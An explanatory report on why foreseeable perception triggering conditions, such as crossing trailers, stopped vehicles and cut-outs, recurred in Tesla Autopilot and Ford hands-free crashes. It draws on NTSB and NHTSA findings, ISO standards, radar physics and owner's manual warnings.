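# Why foreseeable perception triggering conditions recurred across automated driving crashes

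## Triggering conditions and what makes one foreseeable

On May 7, 2016, near Williston, Florida, a Tesla Model S running on Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, drove at 74 mph under a semitrailer turning across the highway, killing the car's driver. On March 1, 2019, in Delray Beach, Florida, a Tesla Model 3 running on Autopilot drove at 69 mph under a semitrailer crossing a highway, also killing the car's driver.

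A triggering condition is a circumstance outside the driving system that exposes a weakness in it and sets off a hazardous response, even if no part of the car breaks. In both crashes, the condition was a trailer broadside across the lane. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the independent US accident investigator, found no mechanical failure on the first car. Its report, *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017), describes recorded data with no sign that the software had identified the truck. Collision warning and automatic emergency braking were both switched on, but neither acted. They did not act at Delray Beach either, "due to the system's design limitations", according to the NTSB's brief on that crash, which the AI Incident Database (2020) reproduces. Because the crashes were so similar, it matters who had already described the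 condition and what the developer had done about it.

### From the sensor to the brakes

A driving system consists of sensors (cameras, radar, laser rangefinders, ultrasonic units), computers that process the sensor data, and servos that move the steering, throttle and brakes. *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (Conrad and Schildbach, 2024) describes a typical software design. The software first combines the sensor signals into a list of the objects around the car, which it refreshes every 50 milliseconds. Each entry gives the object's class (such as truck, motorcycle or pedestrian), position, speed, heading and predicted movement over the next six seconds. A planner uses the list to choose a path and a speed, and a controller converts the path and speed into commands for the engine, steering and brakes.

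Suppose a car that relies on a camera is following another car west in the late afternoon. The low sun washes out the part of the image that contains the lead car, so the detection software finds no outline there and leaves the lead car off its list of objects. The rest of the system works properly, but it treats the road as empty, so the following car holds its speed. The camera meets its specification, the code runs as written, and the brakes would have worked if they had received a command.

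Later steps can fail even when detection succeeds. If the camera on the Williston car detected an object that the software could not classify as a vehicle, the cruise control could brake for it only if the radar detected it too. Rules like this reduce false alarms, meaning warnings or braking when there is no real hazard. But they also prevent the car from responding to a real object that is unclassified and detected by only one sensor.

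*Characterization and Mitigation of Insufficiencies in Automated Driving Systems* (Fu, Seemann and colleagues, 2024) describes a car turning right at a T-junction that detected and tracked a pedestrian correctly, but whose software did not predict that the pedestrian would cross. The car did not slow, and the human driver took over. Planning software can also produce a path that the steering and brakes cannot follow. Conrad and Schildbach's planner uses one friction value, with a margin for error, for all the road the car may drive on in the next six seconds, although they note that real friction varies from place to place. On a patch slicker than the margin allows, even working brakes would stop the car later than planned.

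### Insufficiencies, design domains and levels

Engineers call this kind of weakness a functional insufficiency, meaning a limit in the specification or performance of a system that is working as built. The term comes from ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022). Under this standard, developers look for the conditions that expose such limits, while an older standard covers faults. A flipped bit in a memory cell is a fault, whereas a camera that cannot pick out a car against a low sun has a performance insufficiency. If the specification does not require the car to cope with a low sun, it is insufficient too, and tests against it will not reveal the gap.

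The triggering condition in the example is the sun, not the camera. *Evolving Landscapes of Collaborative Testing for ADAS & AD*, from the standards body ASAM, defines triggering conditions as specific conditions of a driving scenario that initiate a system reaction and may lead to a hazardous event. Fu and colleagues list weather, glare and unusual road users as examples. The condition is dangerous only in combination with the weakness, because the same sun does not affect a radar and the same camera may work well at noon.

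Insufficiencies seem to be more common than faults. Fu and colleagues sorted more than 2,500 disengagements, in which a test car dropped out of automated driving, from the reports that companies filed in California for 2021. Insufficiencies caused five times as many disengagements as faults did. The count is rough because companies describe disengagements in differing detail and often ambiguously, and it covers disengagements rather than crashes.

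A developer who cannot fix a weakness can try to keep the car away from the conditions that expose it by limiting the operational design domain (ODD), which is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions the system is designed for. Conrad and Schildbach's sample domain permits the German Autobahn, speeds up to 130 km/h, temperatures from −20 to +50 °C and winds below about 74 km/h. It also excludes pedestrians and bicycles and specifies that "all vehicles drive forward only". A car can enforce some of these conditions, for instance by engaging only on the Autobahn. It cannot make other vehicles drive forward, so that condition is an assumption about other drivers. The sample domain sets no condition on light. That is reasonable for a planner that takes its object list as given, but a complete car built to this domain would still be within it while driving into the sun.

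The level of automation determines whether a human is responsible for noticing when the software misses the car ahead. Under partial automation, or Level 2 on the industry's scale, the system steers and controls speed while a human must watch the road and be ready to step in at any moment. The driver must remain "fully and continuously engaged", according to the *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), a crash-reporting order from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator. Autopilot was a Level 2 system in both Florida crashes. An automated driving system (ADS), a term that covers Levels 3 to 5, does the whole driving task within its design domain, with no human supervising from the driver's seat. At Level 3 a person must still be ready to take over on request, and NHTSA also counts prototypes that carry a safety operator as ADS.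 In the low-sun example, a Level 2 system relies on a driver facing the same glare to notice the missed car, while a fully driverless car has no human driver as a backup.

Many Level 2 cars have a driver monitoring system, which uses steering-wheel torque or a camera to estimate whether the driver is attentive. The Williston car's system measured torque, and it detected the driver's hands for 25 seconds during 37 minutes on Autopilot. Reasonably foreseeable misuse is use that the developer did not intend but could have predicted from ordinary human behaviour. Inattention like this driver's is a strong candidate, because research cited by the NTSB on how badly people monitor automation goes back to 1993. ISO 21448 covers such misuse and excludes only deliberate actions that clearly violate the system's intended use.

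### The investigator and the regulator

Much of the public evidence about these crashes comes from two federal agencies, the NTSB and NHTSA. The NTSB determines the probable cause of an accident and recommends changes, but it cannot enforce them. It does not assign blame, and a statute bars its reports from civil suits for damages. NHTSA has enforcement powers, and since 2021 it has required companies to report certain crashes involving Level 2 systems and ADS. It also investigates possible safety defects in stages, and its *Resources Related to Investigations and Recalls* gives targets of eight months for a preliminary evaluation and 18 months for an engineering analysis. *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3* (Lambert, 2026) reports that the agency is investigating openpilot, comma.ai's driver-assistance software, after five crashes into stopped vehicles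 killed three people.

An investigation may lead to a recall, a formal safety-defect filing. According to NHTSA's *Vehicle Recalls*, a recall follows when the manufacturer or the agency determines that a vehicle creates an unreasonable safety risk or fails minimum safety standards. The manufacturer must then repair or replace the product, refund its price or, rarely, buy the vehicle back. For driving systems, the repair is usually a software update. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened preliminary evaluation PE26003 into Avride's automated driving system* describes one such case. NHTSA opened the evaluation in May 2026 after 16 crashes of Avride's automated cars in Texas. In August it received the company's recall of 223 vehicles, all of which were due to get new software by the end of that month.

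NHTSA closed its Williston investigation in January 2017, having identified no defect and no incident in which the systems "did not perform as designed". In September the NTSB concluded that the design had contributed to the driver's overreliance, because it permitted him to disengage from driving for long periods. Both conclusions can be right, because a functional insufficiency is a case in which a system performs as designed but the design is inadequate.

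The NTSB also criticised the regulator, NHTSA, after the Delray Beach crash. The NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer* lists among the contributing factors NHTSA's failure to develop a way to verify that manufacturers limit Level 2 systems to the conditions they were designed for. The NTSB had recommended such a method in 2017. By 2020, its board members were frustrated that Tesla had ignored earlier recommendations and that NHTSA had not acted on those it received, according to Insurance Journal's *Tesla, Drivers, Regulators All to Blame for Fatal Crash, Says Safety Board* (2020).

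### Prior notice

Prior notice is a record, dated before the crash, that names the triggering condition. These records vary considerably in what they show about the developer's knowledge.

An earlier incident shows that a triggering condition occurs on real roads and what can result. NHTSA's crash-reporting rules define notice of an incident broadly, as information from any source in any form, including media reports and lawsuits, whether or not the company has verified it. By that standard, Tesla had notice of the crossing-trailer problem well before the Delray Beach crash, because the NTSB had addressed recommendations to the company after the Williston crash. But an earlier incident does not show that the developer understood the cause. If the car or its software changed between the two incidents, the second failure may look the same but have a different cause.

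The developer writes the owner's manual, so it is good evidence of what the company had in mind. In its manual, Tesla warned drivers that Autosteer, the steering half of Autopilot, was "intended for use only on highways and limited-access roads". This warning named a type of road but did not mention a trailer across it. It was one of 16 warnings in the manual's ten-page driver-assistance section. A warning doesn't show how often the system fails, and a cautious company may warn of things it has never tested.

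Published research shows what the field knew, but not whether any Tesla engineer had read it. In 2007 NHTSA began a project to develop tests for automatic braking. The project identified eight types of crash between vehicles but could not validate tests for the two closest to the Williston crash, straight crossing paths and left turns across a vehicle's path. One could argue that a developer therefore had some excuse for leaving crossing traffic out of an emergency brake. That excuse is weaker for a system that also steers the car through junctions while the driver's hands are off the wheel.

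A standard shows what an industry has agreed to look for, but only from the date it is published. ISO 21448 was published in June 2022, so it cannot count as notice for a crash in 2016. Following it also does not guarantee a complete list of triggering conditions. In a master's thesis from Munich, *Developing a Tool-Assisted Approach for Triggering Condition Analysis with ISO 21448 Compliance*, Wan (2025) states that no mature method yet exists for identifying these conditions systematically.

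The developer's own records, such as test logs, hazard analyses and data from customers' cars, are the closest thing to direct proof of what it knew, but outsiders seldom see them. After the Williston crash, the NTSB needed Tesla's help to read the car's data because no commercial tool could do it. A log entry proves that information reached the company, but not that anyone looked at it. Sometimes the information never arrives. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) found that Ford's data-collection programs did not transmit direct signs of a crash, such as airbag deployment.

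### Missed, accepted or inadequately repaired

A known condition can still contribute to a crash if the developer missed it, accepted it or repaired it inadequately. In the low-sun example, the developer missed the condition if its analysis never listed glare. It accepted the condition if it listed glare but did not address it, perhaps reasoning that the driver would be watching or that braking at every washed-out image would cause constant false alarms. The repair was inadequate if the developer changed the camera's exposure settings but its cars still hit things at sunset.

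Accepting a triggering condition is not misconduct in itself, because no car can handle every condition. The dispute is over whether the reason for accepting it was good enough. Outsiders usually need a manual or an internal document to tell an accepted condition from a missed one, because both leave the product unchanged.

Williston looks like acceptance. The NTSB concluded that the car's system was not designed to identify a truck crossing its path. NHTSA had already surveyed a dozen manufacturers during its own investigation, and none indicated that its emergency braking was designed for crossing-path collisions in any model up to 2016. (The survey came after the crash, so it is not prior notice, but it describes design decisions that came before.)

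Delray Beach is harder to classify because it involved both a change to driver monitoring that did not prevent the crash and a gap that Tesla had left open in limiting where Autopilot could run. In September 2016, Tesla had shortened the time a driver could go hands-off before a warning and had begun to lock Autosteer for up to an hour after three warnings. Drivers could still engage Autopilot on any road with adequate lane markings. At Delray Beach, the car detected no steering torque from the driver in the last 7.7 seconds before the crash and issued no warning.

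### How narrowly to describe a condition

Whether a condition was foreseeable depends heavily on how specific its description is. "An obstacle in the road" was foreseeable before anyone built a driving system, but a description that broad would put every developer at fault for every collision. Many drivers never encounter "a pickup towed backwards at an angle", and since no two crashes are alike, enough detail of that kind would make any crash unforeseeable.

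In both Florida crashes, a trailer was across the lane on a road open to side traffic, and the car's collision-avoidance system did not respond. The details differed. At Williston, an oncoming truck turned left across the car's path, and the car hit the right side of the trailer. At Delray Beach, the truck came out of a farm's private driveway, and the car hit the left side. Insurance Journal called the crashes "remarkably similar", which is a more useful description for preventing the second crash than one that separates them by these details.

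A useful description of a triggering condition is narrow enough to identify a particular weakness and broad enough that an engineer could have written it before the crash. "Low sun hides the vehicle ahead from the camera" meets both criteria. Adding the vehicle's make and colour would make the description too narrow, unless colour is part of the reason the camera fails.

Starting from the weakness also helps engineers find some of the odd cases. An engineer who writes "all vehicles drive forward only" into a design domain can ask what would make that assumption false, and reasonable answers include a car reversing along the shoulder or a truck being towed backwards. Engineers are unlikely to think of the backwards pickup by trying to imagine strange vehicles. These answers are much easier to think of after a crash than before it, so a dated record is better evidence of foreseeability than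 anyone's later sense that the danger was obvious.

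## Sensor limits and owner's manual warnings

Adaptive cruise control holds a speed that the driver sets and slows down to keep a gap behind the vehicle ahead. Autopilot and other Level 2 systems use it to control their speed. ISO's *Transport information and control systems* (2002), the first edition of the standard ISO 15622, did not require adaptive cruise control to respond to stationary targets, such as stopped cars. A manufacturer whose system would not respond to them had to inform the driver "at least by a statement in the vehicle owner's manual". The weakness was therefore documented by October 2002, more than thirteen years before the Williston crash.

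### Why radar struggles with stopped objects

A car's radar measures distance by timing the echoes of radio waves, and speed by the change in their frequency. If the car approaches an object at speed v, the echo's frequency rises by 2v/λ, where λ is the wavelength. Many car radars work at 77 GHz, which gives a wavelength of 3.9 millimetres. At 70 mph, the frequency of the echo from a stationary object rises by about 16 kHz, while that from a car ahead doing 65 mph rises by about 1 kHz.

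Radar can easily pick out moving traffic by its speed, but a stopped car is hard to distinguish from signs, guardrails, parked cars and bridges. If the car carrying the radar is travelling at 70 mph, all of them approach it at about that speed. Even a sign five metres to the side and 100 metres ahead approaches at 69.9 mph. The radar can also measure the angle to the left or right, which places that sign outside the lane on a straight road. On a bend, however, a sign or guardrail may be directly in front of the car, and a bridge crosses the lane on any road.

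Measuring height would distinguish the bridge from the car, but early radars did not do this. Schneider (2003), who worked at DaimlerChrysler, wrote that conventional cruise-control radars reported each object's distance, horizontal angle, relative speed and reflectivity, and judged their resolution too coarse for reliable obstacle warnings or emergency braking. Diewald, Klappstein and colleagues (2011) also described the missing height measurement in *Radar-interference-based bridge identification for collision avoidance systems*, writing that without resolution in elevation, a bridge across the lane may look similar to a stationary obstacle.

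If a radar is half a metre above the road and a bridge is five metres above it, the bridge is only 1.7 degrees above the radar's horizontal from 150 metres away. A car at 70 mph needs about 62 metres to stop under hard braking (0.8 g). At that distance the bridge is still only about 4 degrees up, so the car no longer has room to stop by the time the bridge is clearly above the radar's horizontal.

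Engineers had ideas for recovering the height. A radar wave can travel straight to an object or bounce off the road on the way, and waves taking the two paths alternately reinforce and cancel each other as the car approaches. The higher the object, the faster this pattern changes. On a flat road, the echo from the bridge in the example would fade and return eight or nine times between 150 and 75 metres, while the echo from a reflector at bumper height would do so about once. Diewald and colleagues proposed an algorithm that identifies bridges from this pattern. At General Motors, Colburn, Altan and colleagues (2009), in *Method of estimating target elevation utilizing radar data fusion*, had already sought a patent on estimating height from combined radar data to reduce false alerts. Engineers at two large carmakers were therefore working on the problem at least five years before the Williston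 crash. A conference paper and a patent application do not establish whether either method was reliable enough for a production car.

Without a reliable measure of height, a designer must trade needless braking against failing to brake for stopped vehicles. Suppose a car passes one bridge or overhead sign per mile and mistakes one in a thousand for a stopped vehicle. It would brake needlessly about every thousand miles, perhaps with a truck close behind.

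A common solution was to discount any object that the sensors had never detected moving. This rule removes bridges and signs, but it also removes any vehicle that stopped before it came within range. Ford's hands-free system still followed the rule in 2024. The NTSB found that above 65 mph, its cruise control did not slow for a vehicle that the sensors had never interpreted as moving. Chip makers also supply filters for echoes from stationary objects. Texas Instruments' *Dynamic Clutter Removal* (2024) describes an optional step, in demonstration software for blind-spot radar, that eliminates reflections from the road and from stationary roadside objects.

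Under this rule, the software can treat two cars stopped at the same spot differently. It identifies a car as a vehicle and can stop behind it if the radar tracked the car as it braked to a halt, but it has no such history for a car that was already stopped when the radar detected it.

The problem is worst in what engineers call a cut-out, when a lead vehicle changes lanes and reveals a stopped one. The NTSB's *Rear-End Collision Between a Car Operating with Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2019) describes a cut-out in Culver City, California, in January 2018. A Tesla on Autopilot was following a large vehicle in slow traffic. Three to four seconds before the crash, that vehicle moved right to avoid a fire truck stopped across the lane. With no vehicle to follow, the Tesla accelerated from 21 to 31 mph towards its set speed of 80 mph. It detected a stationary object about 22 feet away,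 0.49 seconds before impact, and the emergency brake did not activate.

Other manufacturers' systems had similar problems. In 2018 Euro NCAP, the European crash-test programme, examined driver assistance in ten car models, and the NTSB noted that several performed inadequately when approaching a stationary vehicle.

ISO's *Intelligent transport systems* (2010), the edition in force when the Williston driver died, kept the exemption for stationary targets and the duty to disclose it. *Intelligent transport systems* (2018) kept both and extended the exemption to slow-moving targets. The draft fourth edition of *Intelligent transport systems* still does not require systems to react to stationary or slow-moving targets. ISO opened a twelve-week ballot on the draft in May 2026.

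### Why the side of a trailer was harder still

A truck crossing at right angles can resemble a stationary object on radar because its sideways motion adds nothing to the closing speed. The echo from its trailer has the same 16 kHz Doppler shift as the echo from a bridge.

The 2018 edition of ISO 15622 leads to the same result through its definition of a slow-moving object. It counts an object as slow-moving if its speed along the car's line of travel is below 1 metre per second or 10 per cent of the car's speed, whichever is greater. A truck crossing at 20 mph has almost no speed in that direction, so on a literal reading, the edition in force at the time of the Delray Beach crash did not require cruise control to react to a crossing truck.

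A camera should help here, because a trailer is large and does not look like a bridge. The Model S had a single one-megapixel monochrome camera, according to the trade magazine Electronic Design, and it sent its images to a Mobileye processor. NHTSA's *PE 16-007* (2017), the report that closed the agency's Williston investigation, states that the processor relied on a large dataset of images of the rears of vehicles to classify targets.

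This kind of software uses examples to find the patterns that distinguish a vehicle from its surroundings. Seen from behind, most vehicles have a compact outline, a pair of tail lights and wheels at the two lower corners. The side of a semitrailer is a long, flat panel with a gap underneath and wheels near the ends. A collection of rear views gives the software little basis for classifying that panel as a vehicle, and NHTSA noted that the side of a trailer would not be a "true" target in the dataset. Rear views were a sensible choice because the emergency brake was meant to prevent rear-end collisions, but they did not cover the side views that occur on any road with crossing traffic.

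Tesla's emergency brake also required the camera and the radar to agree before it acted. This greatly reduces false alarms if the two sensors make mistakes independently. For example, if each sensor detects 95 per cent of real hazards and raises a false alarm once in a thousand opportunities, together they detect about 90 per cent of hazards and raise a false alarm once in a million. But the crossing trailer was a poor target for the radar because of its motion and for the camera because of its shape, and average detection rates do not account for such shared weaknesses.

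Well before 2016, researchers on an automatic braking project that NHTSA began in 2007 ran a trial in which a target crossed the car's path. In their final report from September 2011, which NHTSA quotes, the researchers wrote that the target was usually "recognized very late or not at all prior to impact". They also described how hard it was to brake for such crashes without causing more false activations, and they did not expect carmakers to offer the feature soon.

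After the Williston crash, the agency tested a Model S and a Mercedes C300 with a realistic dummy vehicle. Both cars avoided most of the rear-end collisions, but neither responded effectively when the dummy crossed or turned across the car's path. The Mercedes result suggests that this was a limit of the technology at the time, not of Tesla's system alone.

### The driver as backup

ISO 15622 could exempt stopped vehicles because it assumed a driver was controlling the rest of the car. With cruise control alone, the driver still steers and so has a reason to keep looking at the road. Level 2 systems also steer, but many kept the same cruise control, with the same gap in handling stopped vehicles.

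Psychologists had doubted for decades that people could supervise a machine in this way. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial process control, Lisanne Bainbridge argued that designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, including noticing when the automation fails. She cited vigilance experiments in which even motivated people could not watch effectively for more than about half an hour when little happened. If she was right, improving a Level 2 system can make the driver a worse backup, because failures become rarer and the driver gets less practice at catching them.

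In 2012 General Motors published a study of where drivers looked while a car controlled its speed, or both its speed and its steering. Most glances away from the road lasted three seconds or less. NHTSA used the data in its Williston report and described distractions of more than seven seconds as "uncommon, but foreseeable". The agency also asked Tesla what kinds of misuse it had considered. Tesla's engineers had considered drivers who stopped paying attention, fell asleep or became incapacitated while using Autopilot. NHTSA judged at the time that the company's safeguards dealt adequately with these risks.

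### What carmakers wrote in their manuals

Volvo Cars' *Radar sensor*, a page from the 2014 V60 manual, states that adaptive cruise control does not brake for people, animals, bicycles or motorcycles, "Nor for oncoming, slow or stationary vehicles and objects". Volvo also told owners not to use it at junctions, in heavy rain or snow, or in poor visibility. In *Driver support*, an undated chapter of its XC70 manual, Volvo warned that detection was much worse when heavy rain or slush blocked the radar or when the vehicle ahead was travelling at a very different speed. For a car moving at motorway speed, a stopped vehicle ahead is an extreme case of that speed difference.

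BMW's manual for the 2016 7 Series had the clearest wording on crossing traffic, listing among the system's limitations that cruise control did not decelerate for it. The manual also warned that the system might not restore the following distance if a vehicle swerved into the lane or if the car approached a truck rapidly. Volvo's manual for the 2016 XC90 covered cut-outs. NHTSA cited these manuals in its Williston report and said Tesla's was less specific.

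Tesla's manual for the 2016 Model S mostly described suitable roads. In wording quoted by the NTSB, Tesla described the car's cruise control as primarily for "dry, straight roads, such as highways and freeways". The company told drivers not to use cruise control on city streets or where traffic conditions were constantly changing, and also warned about slippery surfaces and poor weather. For the collision-avoidance features, Tesla listed a few situations in which the car might not detect a vehicle, but added that the list was not exhaustive and that the features might fail for many other reasons.

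Tesla was more precise about stopped vehicles, at least in the Model S manual that the NTSB quoted after the Culver City crash. Tesla warned that cruise control might not brake for stationary vehicles, especially above 50 mph and when "a vehicle you are following moves out of your driving path". The crash closely matched this description except for the speed. The Tesla never exceeded 31 mph in the last seconds before the crash, so an owner who remembered the 50 mph figure might have felt safe in slow traffic.

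Suzuki's manual for the Baleno listed stopped vehicles, trucks with low backs, car carriers and vehicles with oddly shaped loads among the things its radar might not detect. The next passage listed overpasses, pedestrian bridges and road signs among the things that might set the system off by mistake. The manual is undated, so it cannot serve as prior notice for any particular crash, but it shows that a carmaker could explain the trade-off between missed detections and false activations to ordinary owners in a few lines.

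Newer manuals did not necessarily disclose more about system limits. In the 2022 Mustang Mach-E manual, Ford warned that collision warning and emergency braking had a limited ability to detect "vehicles at night without tail lights". According to the NTSB, however, the manual did not specifically address limits in responding to stationary vehicles. It also did not state that, above 65 mph, cruise control would not slow the car for a stationary vehicle it had detected. Ford warned generally that cruise control "is not a crash warning or avoidance system".

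The Ford manual could have misled even an attentive reader. It stated that the collision warning and emergency braking systems detected vehicles ahead, moving or stationary, up to the car's maximum speed. These systems were separate from cruise control, but few owners would know which system was responsible for slowing the car at a given moment. Ford representatives told investigators that they would not expect emergency braking of this generation to act on a stopped vehicle when the car was travelling at high speed at night.

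The omission is also hard to reconcile with ISO 15622, which by then had called for a statement in the manual for twenty years. The clause is worded loosely enough that Ford could argue it covers only systems designed not to respond to stationary vehicles at all, whereas its cruise control did respond to them below 65 mph. That reading defeats the clause's purpose, because a driver on a motorway needs to know the speeds at which the system does not respond to a stopped car.

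### From a warning to what the company knew

A warning in an owner's manual usually shows that the company knew of the danger, but it is not necessarily an admission that the company sold the car in disregard of it. When BMW wrote that its system would not slow for cross traffic, someone at BMW knew of that limit. Tesla could hardly have described a cut-out without understanding the sequence of events that makes one dangerous.

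A specific warning is better evidence of what a company knew than a vague one. Tesla's manual also contained the sentence "Many unforeseen circumstances can impair the operation of Autosteer", which identifies no condition. Volvo's "poor visibility" is more specific, but it could mean fog, spray or a low sun, so it is weak evidence that the company had analysed any one of them. Lawyers have good reasons to add broad warnings, since a company may be liable for failing to warn of a danger and adding a warning carries little risk.

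ISO 15622 called for a statement about stationary targets from 2002 onwards, so a manufacturer could have included even a specific warning just to follow the standard, without running any tests of its own. The warning would still show that the company knew of the limitation.

None of these passages gives owners a failure rate. AAA (2021), the American motoring organisation, measured one for automatic emergency braking in simulated rain. The test cars hit a simulated stationary vehicle in 17 per cent of runs at 25 mph and in 33 per cent at 35 mph. Owners could learn from Volvo's warning that heavy rain worsened performance, but not that a system might fail in a third of attempts at an ordinary town speed. The comparison is approximate because Volvo's warning concerned cruise control rather than emergency braking. A developer may have had such figures internally, but the manuals do not show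 whether it did.

A warning also doesn't prove that a remedy existed. For stopped vehicles, the evidence is mixed. Besides the research on measuring height, there is NHTSA's record that a Tesla update after October 2015 added braking for stationary objects in the car's path, so a partial remedy was in production by early 2017. But the Culver City car, running software from December 2017, still hit a fire truck. A remedy for crossing traffic looks more distant, since none of the dozen manufacturers NHTSA surveyed had designed their brakes for it.

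A specific warning in an owner's manual is good evidence that the developer knew of a condition, but the lack of one is poor evidence that it did not. Ford knew about the limitation its manual omitted, because it had chosen the 65 mph limit deliberately, citing the danger of false alarms. Anyone who judged Ford's knowledge by the manual would have classed the condition as missed, when the company had accepted it.

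### Why a warning is a weak remedy

One view is that a carmaker has done its part if it clearly warns of a condition it knows about and cannot fix, and that a driver who ignores the warning takes on the risk. The NTSB gave this view some weight. In its probable cause statements for both the Williston and Culver City crashes, it mentioned that the driver had used the system in ways that went against Tesla's instructions. In both statements, it also cited a design that let the driver disengage from driving.

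A warning in the owner's manual moves responsibility to the driver without making the car any more likely to stop. The Culver City driver told the NTSB that he received a manual when he bought the car but did not read it. He had learned to use Autopilot from a salesman at a Tesla dealership. NHTSA had already written, in a footnote to its Williston report, that drivers should read the manual but do not always do so, and that manufacturers therefore have a responsibility "to design with the inattentive driver in mind".

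Reading the manual would not have been enough, because a driver also has to recall the right warning in time, and a cut-out may leave only three or four seconds. Drivers who are watching the road will probably brake for a fire truck whether or not they remember the manual, and having read it doesn't help drivers who are looking elsewhere. The warning helps most when a driver sees the hazard but waits for the car to react.

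An owner's manual does not warn people outside the car. The three people who died in the two Ford crashes of 2024 were drivers of the stopped vehicles, and they had no part in any agreement between Ford and its customers.

Safety engineers commonly rank ways of reducing a hazard by how little they depend on human behaviour. Removing the hazard through design is best, followed by guards and automatic limits. Warnings and training come last, for hazards that remain. For stopped vehicles, a sensor that distinguishes a car from a bridge would rank highest. A system that cannot run at speeds where it does not respond to stopped cars would come next, and the warning in the owner's manual would come last. NHTSA's list of design factors for Level 2 systems, based on its research from 2014, covers more than one rank, since it includes telling drivers about limitations, monitoring their attention,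 and restricting the system on roads that do not suit it.

The 2016 Tesla Model S had both automatic limits and warnings, which the NTSB called hard and soft constraints. The hard constraints applied whether or not the driver had read the warnings. For example, the driver could not activate Autopilot without a fastened seat belt, and cruise control would not hold more than 45 mph when the car could not determine the speed limit. The instruction to use Autosteer only on roads with entry and exit ramps was a soft constraint, which the car did not enforce.

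Warnings are still useful where nothing better is available, if they are specific enough to act on. A Mach-E owner who knew about the speed threshold could have set the cruise control to 64 mph, or at least stopped expecting it to brake at 75 mph for a stalled car. The warning that the system "is not a crash warning or avoidance system" gives that owner no reason to choose one speed over another.

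## Crossing trucks and roads the system was not designed for, 2016–2023

In three fatal crashes between 2016 and 2023, a Tesla on Autopilot hit the side of a tractor-trailer crossing a road open to side traffic. Tesla told owners to use Autosteer on highways with entry and exit ramps, where trucks do not cross the road because vehicles join and leave in the direction of travel. Its cars did not enforce this instruction. If they had, Autopilot would have been off in all three crashes.

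### Williston, Delray Beach and Warrenton

On the day of the Williston crash, the driver left Cedar Key on State Road 24, a two-lane road with no central divider, and later turned onto US Highway 27A. Highway 27A had four lanes and a wide grass median, but it had junctions, business entrances and private driveways. Just under two minutes before the crash, he raised his set speed to 74 mph, 9 mph over the limit.

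The NTSB calculated that the car driver and the truck driver had up to 10.4 seconds to see each other. The weather was clear and the sun was high behind the car, so glare does not explain the failure. The car's cruise control had detected no vehicle ahead for the last 95 seconds. The side of the trailer was hard for both the radar and the camera to detect, and neither the car nor its driver braked or steered away.

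A truck crossing this kind of road was an ordinary hazard. In 2014, researchers compared the costs of 17 types of heavy-truck crash that radio links between vehicles might prevent. Crashes on straight crossing paths at junctions without signals ranked second, at $3.8 billion a year. The ten miles of US-27A around the Williston junction had 84 crashes in five years, four of them fatal.

In March 2019, in Delray Beach, a truck leaving a farm driveway slowed at a stop sign but did not stop, and crossed US Highway 441 at about 11 mph. A Tesla hit the trailer just behind its midpoint at 69 mph, and neither the car nor the driver had braked. According to Engadget's *NTSB criticizes Tesla Autopilot design in Model 3 crash report*, Tesla's analysis found that Autopilot had not treated the truck as a threat.

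A rough calculation suggests that the car at Delray Beach had room to stop. At Williston, the car hit the truck about 45 feet behind its front end. If the distance was similar at Delray Beach, the front of the truck entered the car's path nearly three seconds before the crash, when the car was about 280 feet away. A car braking hard from 69 mph stops in about 200 feet. A system that recognised the truck within about three-quarters of a second could therefore have stopped the car in time.

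The five miles of highway around the crash site had about 34 intersections and private driveways, so a car traveling at 69 mph would pass one every eight seconds on average. A vehicle was bound to pull out of one of them eventually, even though nobody could have predicted which driveway a truck would pull out of on a given morning.

The NTSB's probable cause for both Florida crashes began with the truck driver's failure to yield and also included the car driver's inattention. But the NTSB criticized Tesla more directly after the Delray Beach crash, naming "the company's failure to limit the use of the system" to suitable conditions as a contributing factor.

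The third crash took place in Warrenton, Virginia, in July 2023. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) reports that a 2023 Model Y travelling at highway speed hit the side of a turning tractor-trailer on a rural highway with cross traffic. NHTSA inspected the car and the scene, and judged that an attentive driver would have seen the truck in time to avoid it. Its account does not include the car's exact speed or what the software detected. The crash is therefore better evidence about where drivers could use Autopilot than about how its perception failed.

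Tesla changed Autopilot's sensors and software considerably over these seven years, so the three cars may have missed the trucks for different reasons. Tesla could have addressed the danger without solving the perception problem by restricting Autopilot to roads without cross traffic.

### Road type in Tesla's software

Tesla's software in the Williston car already used a commercial map from the company HERE to classify roads as "preferred" or "non-preferred". State Road 24 was non-preferred because it lacked a central divider, so Autopilot would go no more than 5 mph over the speed limit there. On US-27A, a preferred road, it would have allowed up to 90 mph. The driver could still turn on Autosteer on either road.

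Tesla's September 2016 update also used the preferred-road label to decide when to warn drivers who had taken their hands off the wheel. The company was therefore willing to use the map to change how Autopilot behaved, but not to switch it off.

Disabling Autopilot on non-preferred roads would have made it unavailable on State Road 24 but not on US-27A, where the driver died. A divider separates opposing traffic, but a truck can still turn across the road through a gap. To exclude crossing traffic, Tesla would have had to restrict Autopilot to roads that vehicles can enter only by ramps.

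Florida's transport department classed US-27A as a "rural principal arterial other", a category that allows driveways and level junctions. Interstates and other freeways are in separate categories with tighter control of access. A rule limiting the system to roads with full access control would have excluded US-27A.

Tesla's manual was less precise, because it mentioned ramps in only some of its descriptions of suitable roads. NTSB board member Christopher Hart pointed out in a separate statement on the Williston report that US-27A was arguably a highway. A driver who had missed the mention of ramps could reasonably have believed that Autopilot was suitable there.

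### How a map-based limit works

A map-based limit, often called geofencing, compares the car's position with a stored list of permitted roads. The car estimates its position from satellite signals and matches it to a short segment of road on a digital map. Each segment has attributes, such as whether a barrier or median divides the road and whether vehicles can enter only by ramps. The driver can turn the system on only if these attributes meet the developer's rule.

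The software must also detect the end of the permitted stretch in advance, because a sudden shutdown could leave nobody steering. At 70 mph, a ten-second warning must start about 1,000 feet before the boundary. If the driver does not respond, the system needs another safe response, such as slowing down while still steering.

Maps contain errors, and a satellite position that is off by a few metres may place a car on a freeway when it is on the service road alongside. Roadworks can put crossing construction vehicles on a road that normally has none. A developer can reduce these problems by using cameras to check the car's position and by updating the map often, but some wrong decisions will remain.

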